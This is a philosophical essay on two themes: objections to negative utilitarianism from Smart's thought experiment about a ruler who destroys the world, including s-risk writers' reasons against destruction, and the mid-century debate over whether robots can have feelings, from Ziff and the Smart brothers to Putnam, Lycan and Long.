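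Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist illustrate how the mild view is compatible with Smart's argument. In 1995 they wrote that their intuitions "revealed" them as members of the negative utilitarian family, and Knutsson lists them among the philosophers who endorse the elimination argument. People who give suffering extra weight can use Smart's argument to explain why they do not give weight only to suffering.

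Ord has a separate objection to them. Suppose that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, and that this would make each of their lives better. If w is greater than 2, the theory still forbids the exchange. Knutsson replies that Ord's everyday examples, such as going to the gym or running for a bus to the theatre, may not involve real suffering, or may prevent more suffering later. This is a fair point about the gym, but it does not address the exchange of 5 for 10, which Ord can stipulate.

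Another of Ord's forms, "lexical" negative utilitarianism, counts happiness only when two options contain equal suffering. The ruler in the example would still use the weapon, because the world contains 10 units of suffering and an empty world contains 0. Under this view, the ruler would spare a paradise without any suffering, since destroying it would reduce happiness without reducing suffering, but a single pinprick there would be enough to justify using the weapon.

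In Ord's remaining form of negative utilitarianism, happiness can outweigh minor suffering, but no amount of happiness can outweigh some severe suffering. People who hold this view can easily dismiss the pinprick example. They can dismiss Smart's ruler less easily, because the future will almost certainly include some torture, and many of them think torture is past the threshold. Ord objects that there must then be two almost identical levels of pain, only one of which happiness can outweigh. Knutsson replies that the boundary could be vague, just as some men are bald and others are not even though no exact number of hairs separates them.

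Knutsson also suggests that the value of happiness might have a ceiling. If happiness can never be worth more than 1 million units, it can outweigh suffering of 500,000 but not of 2 million. This avoids a sharp boundary between two levels of pain, but it also has an odd result. In a world with 5 million units of happiness and 500,000 of suffering, the happiness is worth the maximum of 1 million, so the ruler should preserve the world. If the world had four times as many people with the same kinds of lives, its suffering would be 2 million, its happiness would still be worth only 1 million, and the ruler should destroy it.

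The surest way to avoid Smart's conclusion is to give up the idea that only the total amount of suffering matters. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* says that one can combine an asymmetry between suffering and happiness with other values that forbid attempts to destroy the world. For example, someone might believe that relieving suffering is our most urgent duty and also that people have a right not to be killed. The critique also objects that Ord sets out to refute the asymmetry, which many philosophers accept, but often attacks a utilitarian theory that few of them hold. This objection is justified in the case of Smart's argument, because his conclusion follows only if nothing except the amount of suffering can make an act wrong.

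Only some additional values would forbid what the ruler does, though. Knutsson imagines a theory on which well-being and beauty are valuable and people should be courageous. It could still require a brave person to replace the world with a happier and more beautiful one. To forbid the ruler's act, a theory needs a duty specifically against killing that holds even when a great deal of suffering is at stake.

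### Why writers on s-risks reject destruction

Many suffering-focused writers now work on s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has ever existed on Earth. An s-risk does not have to threaten humanity's survival. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The organisation argues that people whose main priority is reducing suffering should address s-risks before extinction risks, because preventing extinction makes a future more likely but often does little to improve it.

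Tomasik (2011) argues against trying to stop space colonisation, although he thinks it would probably cause more suffering than it prevents. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, an essay he updated until 2019, puts the chance of this at about 70 percent. A critic might understandably suspect writers with such views of wanting humanity to end. But Tomasik reasons that most people care a great deal about humanity's survival, so a small group that fought them would almost certainly lose. If the group cooperated, it could ask for safeguards against suffering in return, and would have a good chance of getting some of what it wanted.

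Brian Tomasik compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating once but both can gain from cooperating over time. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the most successful strategies were never the first to cheat. Tomasik also worries that nobody will listen to people who care about suffering if "suffering reducer" comes to mean someone who threatens the rest of humanity. He would rather they try to make the future more humane than try to affect whether it happens.

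Another reason concerns wild animals. An essay on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering estimates that humans may have reduced wild-animal populations by 10 percent or more, mainly by taking over their habitats. It also estimates that the typical person prevents about 14 million insect-years of suffering each year. At about ten insect deaths per insect-year, one American birth would prevent some 11 billion insect births over a 79-year lifespan. The essay describes these figures as enormously uncertain, and they depend on whether insects suffer at all. If they are even roughly right, human extinction would increase wild-animal suffering, at least for a while.

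The same essay gives a reason on the other side: humans might later spread animals or other sentient beings to planets that have none. The argument about wild animals therefore does not settle the matter alone, though it does show how little anyone knows about the overall effect. Tomasik illustrates this with a calculation about aliens. Suppose colonisation by compassionate humans would produce 0.5 units of suffering, and colonisation by aliens or by uncompassionate successors of ours would produce 1. If there is an even chance that compassionate humans stay in control, the expected suffering from our colonising space is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Colonising space would then reduce expected suffering if there were a more than 75 percent chance that aliens would otherwise take our place. Tomasik doubts that the chance is so high, but the answer changes with other assumptions, and he says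 this is a main reason for his uncertainty.

Magnus Vinding reaches a similar practical conclusion with less arithmetic. Vinding (2015) argues in *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering* that humanity must engage with the world, rather than opt out of it, to minimise suffering. Vinding (2021), in *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, doubts that even persuading people not to have children is a promising strategy, since it may increase the suffering of non-human animals. He recommends promoting concern for suffering instead. Pearce adds that a campaign to end the world would certainly fail and would frighten people, so a sensible negative utilitarian has a duty to argue against it. He places his hopes in biotechnology, which he thinks could one day abolish suffering without ending anyone's life.

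Knutsson gives a more speculative reason against killing everyone. In a very large universe, there are probably many other agents who reason as we do. If I decide to kill everyone to serve my values, that is some evidence that others will do things I would consider terrible to serve theirs. He thinks classical utilitarians can use this argument just as well as negative utilitarians.

Together, these are good reasons to believe that a negative utilitarian should, in practice, take no part in destroying the world. Critics who call negative utilitarians dangerous fanatics should take these reasons into account. Writers who argue that most consequentialists have a reason to protect humanity can even find some common ground with negative utilitarians. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* points out that future agents might relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe, and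 that work against extinction often promotes peace and international coordination, which suffering-focused writers also want.

But none of this answers Smart, who stipulates in *Negative Utilitarianism* that using the weapon is "bound to diminish suffering". If it also ends all life on Earth for good, like Crisp's asteroid, cooperation no longer matters to the ruler, because nobody will be left to cooperate with and no movement will be left whose reputation could be damaged. If there are no aliens either, no uncertainty remains. A negative utilitarian who refuses to use the weapon in real life because of its side effects must still say that the ruler should use it in this case.

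Some utilitarians would reply that good people should train themselves never to consider such an act. Knutsson rejects this as a defence of either theory. A person with the best possible character might be unable to use the weapon, but on a utilitarian view using it could still be right. The only ways to answer Smart's case are to deny that using the weapon is wicked or to find something wrong with it besides its effect on the amount of suffering.

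Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, discusses the view that human extinction would be better than survival, and remarks that "surely just a few" theorists hold it. Even they need not agree with Smart's ruler, since someone can think that an empty world would be better than ours and also that nobody may kill people to bring it about.

Without relying on utilitarianism, Knutsson (2025) argues in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that it is especially hard to justify exposing people to great harm without their consent when others get the benefit. He would therefore generally limit efforts to prevent extinction to those that do not increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. But he also says that a voluntary extinction free of suffering might be morally very different from an involuntary one, and that death can obviously be a disaster for the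 person who dies. If so, Smart's weapon would cause billions of disasters without any pain. A strict negative utilitarian cannot accept this view of death, because on that theory a painless death is bad only if it makes someone else suffer.

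## Whether robots can have feelings

Within a year of his paper on negative utilitarianism, Smart joined a dispute about whether robots could have feelings. Paul Ziff had started it with "The Feelings of Robots", a short paper in the January 1959 issue of *Analysis*. Ziff thought they obviously could not. He argued partly from the meaning of words such as "tired" and partly from the fact that a robot's maker decides how it behaves.

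### Ziff's two arguments

The argument about words has three steps:

1. Only living creatures can literally have feelings.
2. A robot is a mechanism and is not alive.
3. So a robot cannot literally have feelings.

Douglas Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, defends Ziff's argument and explains its first step as a rule of language that "feels tired" goes only with expressions that refer to living things. Saying that a robot literally feels tired is the same sort of mistake as saying it of a stone or the number 17. Better engineering would not help, because Ziff's objection is about language, not the complexity or expense of building a conscious machine. Ziff also applied the rule to much more than feelings, holding that a robot might calculate but could not literally reason, and that it might voice an apology without making one.

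Ziff did not define life in his paper, so Long uses features from a biology textbook. A living thing is typically an organised system of cells that can feed, grow, respond to stimuli and reproduce. Viruses are hard to classify, but a robot made of metal, plastic and silicon is clearly not alive.

Michael Scriven argued in *Mind* in 1953 that consciousness requires life and that a thing with only mechanical and electrical parts cannot be alive. By 1960 he had changed his mind. He imagined a robot that could not say anything false and had the great literature about feelings stored in its memory. If someone asked this robot whether it had feelings and it answered "Yes", he thought we would have as much reason to believe that it understood the question as we have with other people. The weak point is the guarantee of truthfulness, because it is hard to see how engineers could ensure that a robot's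 reports about its feelings were true unless they already knew which robots had feelings.

Ziff also argued that because robots are programmed, what a robot does "will depend on the whim of the man who makes it". An engineer could build one that acts tired after lifting a feather, or cries out in pain when someone gently caresses it. Nobody would take this as evidence of tiredness or pain, and Ziff concluded that there are psychological truths about the makers of robots but none about robots. Long thinks the same holds when the behaviour is appropriate, since a robot that cries out when someone burns it still does so because an engineer wanted it to.

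The feather example shows that a robot can act tired without being tired. But Ziff needs to show that no robot could ever be tired, and an example of one badly designed robot cannot establish that.

### The two replies in *Analysis*

J. J. C. Smart's "Professor Ziff on Robots" and his younger brother Ninian's "Robots Incorporated" both appeared three months later. Later philosophers said little about either paper, and least about Ninian's. David Chalmers lists both in his bibliography of the philosophy of artificial intelligence but summarises only Ziff, whom he reads as arguing that we should not rely on behaviour. In a footnote to *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009), William Lycan names J. J. C. Smart and Hilary Putnam as Ziff's critics but omits Ninian. Okamoto examines J. J. C. Smart's argument. Putnam and Long discuss neither brother.

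None of these works describes what Ninian Smart argued, so they give no basis for crediting him with later philosophers' objections. They also do not show that his reply influenced anyone.

His brother, J. J. C. Smart, continued to write about machines, which may be one reason people remember him as Ziff's opponent. In 1961 he discussed an argument based on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Some philosophers infer that human minds, which can apparently recognise such truths, are not machines. According to Chalmers's one-line summary, J. J. C. Smart replied that a machine could escape the argument by working out its own syntax inductively.

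### Putnam's robot

Hilary Putnam gave the most thorough early discussion of Ziff in *Robots* (1964). Putnam asks us to imagine a robot called Oscar who is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, meaning that the same psychological laws apply to both, whatever each is made of. If the human brain is a network of neurons running a certain program, an engineer could build a matching network out of flip-flops (electronic switches), and the result would have a human psychology.

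Two isomorphic systems may behave differently, just as two people may. A system can also have a psychology, in Putnam's sense, without being conscious. Claude Shannon's mechanical mice obeyed a psychological theory of conditioning because he built them as models of it, but nobody thought they were conscious.

Putnam also imagines a community of robots who know nothing about their own construction. They say that something "looks red" whenever flip-flop 72 is on inside them. Centuries later their scientists discover the flip-flop, and their philosophers start to argue. Some hold that seeing red is having flip-flop 72 on. Others object that the two phrases differ in meaning, so they must describe different things. The robots would therefore have their own mind–body problem. If so, our puzzlement about how a sensation could be a brain state does not show that we have something robots lack.

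Putnam then takes up several arguments against robot consciousness. One is very close to Ziff's argument from programming, though Putnam does not attribute it to him. It holds that a robot produces behaviour only as a gramophone record produces music, so when we laugh at a robot's joke we are appreciating the programmer's wit. Putnam replies that this ignores robots that learn. If a robot called Oscar starts out as helpless as a baby, grows up among people and eventually makes a joke, the programmer invented the system that made the joke but not the joke itself, and might be no better than anyone else at predicting Oscar's jokes.

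Another argument is that a robot has no character of its own because someone could reprogram it at any time. Putnam compares this to a brain operation that turns a criminal into a good citizen. If the patient can still learn and change, and perhaps even become a criminal again, the surgeons have not turned him into a monster. Since Oscar is isomorphic to us, an engineer could reprogram him only as far as a surgeon could reprogram a person.

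The philosopher Kurt Baier had raised a related problem about pain. An engineer might connect some physical state to pleasure behaviour today and to pain behaviour tomorrow, so the state could not be painful in itself. Putnam answers that this may be true of a jangling in some outlying part of the robot, but not of a complex state of its whole brain. We could similarly reply to Ziff that a robot wired to act exhausted after lifting a feather is probably not isomorphic to us, so his example does not apply to Oscar.

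Putnam's most general objection is that these arguments depend on somebody having made the robots and fixed their behaviour in advance. We might discover that superintelligent creators had made us and anticipated our every word. If the arguments were sound, we would then have to conclude that we had never been conscious. This objection seems decisive against any argument that relies only on a robot's origin and programming. It does not affect Ziff's linguistic argument, because human beings would still be alive, whoever had made them.

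Putnam discusses Ziff by name only in connection with life, and he reports an argument Ziff had used in conversation rather than one from the 1959 text. Suppose something in the garden looks and grows like a flower, but you take it apart and find gears, vacuum tubes and miniature furnaces. You would call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. On this argument, structure rather than behaviour determines whether something is alive. Oscar has the wrong structure, so he is not alive, and what is not alive is not conscious.

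Putnam agrees about the flower but not about Oscar. He argues that we naturally judge plants by their structure because they do not do much, but that the organisation of behaviour matters more for something that looks and acts like an animal or a person. He also imagines two artifacts with the same psychology and the same amount of programming, one made of soft, protoplasm-like material and the other of hardware. On Ziff's view, we might have to call the soft one alive and conscious and the hard one a mere machine. Putnam denies that the meaning of "alive" requires this, speaking for himself and, he is sure, for many other speakers of English.

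He also points out that people can imagine a robot falling in love or hating humans, which should be as impossible as imagining a married bachelor if Ziff is right about what the words mean. Long doubts this kind of evidence because children imagine that dolls have thoughts, and he says that pretending this is different from conceiving of it literally and coherently. His warning about imagination is reasonable in general, but a reader can follow a long novel about a robot in love without losing track of what the author means, and nobody could do that with a novel about a married bachelor. Putnam has probably shown that "Oscar is conscious" is not a contradiction, though he says himself that it could still be false.

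### A decision or a discovery

After rejecting the arguments against Oscar's consciousness, Putnam also rejects the arguments for it. One of his targets is the theory that sensations are identical with brain processes, which J. J. C. Smart had defended in 1959, although Putnam discusses Herbert Feigl's version. If the sensation of red is a certain process in human brains, Oscar apparently does not have the sensation, because he has no such process. But we could equally say that the sensation is either the process in us or the corresponding state of Oscar's circuits, in which case he does have it. Putnam complains that the theory does not help him choose between these two accounts.

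Putnam concludes that there is no correct answer. Whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery", namely whether to treat them as fellow members of our linguistic community. Until we decide, the sentence "Oscar is conscious", said of a robot, is neither true nor false. To support this, he imagines that the robots build robots of their own and wonder whether these are conscious. We would see no reason to believe in some further property, hidden from the robots, that their creations either have or lack. Putnam thinks we are in the same position with Oscar. If we have to decide, he would prefer to count robots as conscious, because he thinks discriminating by the hardness of someone's body parts is as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

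This is hard to accept in the case of pain. If Oscar screams while a mechanic opens his arm, it seems that he either is or isn't suffering, whatever we decide next year. Putnam would say that this assumes a hidden property he sees no reason to believe in. But most people assume that other people have this property, and he offers only an analogy against it. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper at a symposium that December, thought Putnam "too ready to give robots the vote". He did not doubt that in practice we might helplessly accept a robot that talked incessantly, "whatever it amounts to".

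### Why life should matter

Lycan thinks there is a fact about whether a robot has feelings, and that our evidence could suggest that it does. His example is Harry, an android whose behaviour matches that of a talented American adult in every situation and whose internal organisation is very like ours. Lycan argues that we believe other people have feelings because of how they behave, and that Harry gives us the same evidence. We do not normally need to know what is inside someone to tell what they feel, since even a child who knows nothing of biology can see that her mother is in pain. Lycan accepts that some further fact about Harry could defeat this evidence, but he thinks it is up to those who deny that Harry has feelings to find one.

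Lycan considers Ziff's proposal that the further fact is that Harry is not alive, and asks what it is to be alive. A machine could move by itself, regulate its own functions or reproduce, so if that is what life is, such a machine is alive and Ziff's second step is false. A machine probably could not metabolise or consist of protein, but if life is defined that way, Lycan cannot see what it has to do with feeling.

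Ziff could reply that a rule of language needs no such justification. But if there is no reason for the rule, people could change it, and we would again face the decision Putnam described. Long tries to supply a reason. He thinks life matters because it gives a creature needs and interests of its own. An animal seeks food and mates and avoids injury because of the kind of thing it is, and we understand its behaviour in that light, as expressing fear or desire. A fly struggling to get free is trying to escape. If we knew that a crawling beetle was really a battery-driven toy, its movements would not suggest a feeling at all.

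Long therefore denies that Harry gives us the same evidence of feelings as a person does. An actor can reproduce the behaviour of grief without grieving, and Long regards Harry as a kind of puppet with electronic strings. Similarly, a Mars probe's search for rocks reflects the interests of geologists rather than its own. Lycan had pointed out that Harry would gradually develop quirks through faults, bugs and random processes, until people who knew only his original program could not predict his behaviour. Long replies that being unpredictable is not the same as having a mind. If a household robot becomes rude and refuses to serve drinks, it may resent its work, or it may have a damaged circuit.

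This is a better argument than Ziff's because Long explains what a robot lacks. But it shifts the question from life to needs, so Long has to show that only living things can have needs of their own. He says that any goals in a robot ultimately belong to its designers. Lycan's example of Hubert is a problem for this claim. Hubert is a human being whom scientists have assembled from synthetic cells as a molecular duplicate of an ordinary person. Long accepts that Hubert could have a mind, even if his makers had carefully designed him, provided that he develops as a living organism does. It follows that a designer can give a creature interests of its own. Long needs another reason why designers can do this with cells but never with circuits, and he mostly repeats that the robot is not alive.

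Lycan's other example, Henrietta, is a woman with a virus that is destroying her nervous system. Surgeons replace her neurons a few at a time with tiny devices that do the same work, and then perhaps much of the rest of her body. Her personality, her poetry and her descriptions of her experiences do not change. Anyone who thinks that machines cannot feel has to say that at some point she stopped feeling, although she would indignantly deny it. Lycan adds that if losing her biology also means she has died, her friends should hold a funeral for her, even though she could still tell them which hymns she would like.

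Long at first thought that Henrietta would stop being a subject of feelings once she was brain dead. By 2010 he was less sure. If the surgeons replaced only her nervous system and left her with living organs and limbs, he thought she might still count as a living organism with human needs. If they replaced everything, the result would be an android repeating "outdated information" about Henrietta's feelings. This is plausible for hunger, since the android has no use for food, but Long also includes her interest in her relatives and friends, and it is hard to see why new materials would make information about that interest outdated.

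### Asking ordinary speakers

Since Ziff appealed to the way people talk, one might try to settle the matter by asking them. McLaughlin and Rose (2018), in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, tested a view they call nomological behaviorism, which holds that a robot disposed to behave exactly like a conscious being would, by a law of nature, be conscious too. They asked people without philosophical training about hypothetical robots of silicon and steel and about familiar biological creatures with the same behavioral dispositions. Participants largely denied that the robots would have the sensations they attributed to the creatures.

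The result counts against Lycan's claim that common sense would treat Harry like anyone else, but it gives Ziff less support than it seems to. People deny that pigs fly without thinking that "pigs fly" is a contradiction, and the participants may likewise have thought that "a robot feels pain" is false but intelligible. The robots differed from the animals in material as well as in not being alive, so the overall finding does not show which difference mattered. Lycan reports that, in his experience, young children refuse to treat computers as people because computers are not alive. This is closer to the evidence Ziff needs, but it is only an informal observation.

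Long admits that the concept of a mind might stretch to include androids if people lived with them and talked about their feelings every day. But he prefers to say that people would be using the words in a secondary sense, as children do when they say that a doll is in pain. The roboticist Cynthia Breazeal uses plain emotion words for certain computational processes in her machines, and puts "emotion" in quotation marks when she means an analogy with the emotions of animals or humans. But the words people choose don't determine whether a machine has feelings.

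McLaughlin and Rose regard it as an open question whether the laws of nature allow conscious robots. For all anyone knows, they write, those laws might rule out a conscious robot just as they rule out a machine that sends information faster than light. In that case Ziff would have been right that robots cannot have feelings, but only scientific investigation could show it, and the rules for using "tired" would be irrelevant.
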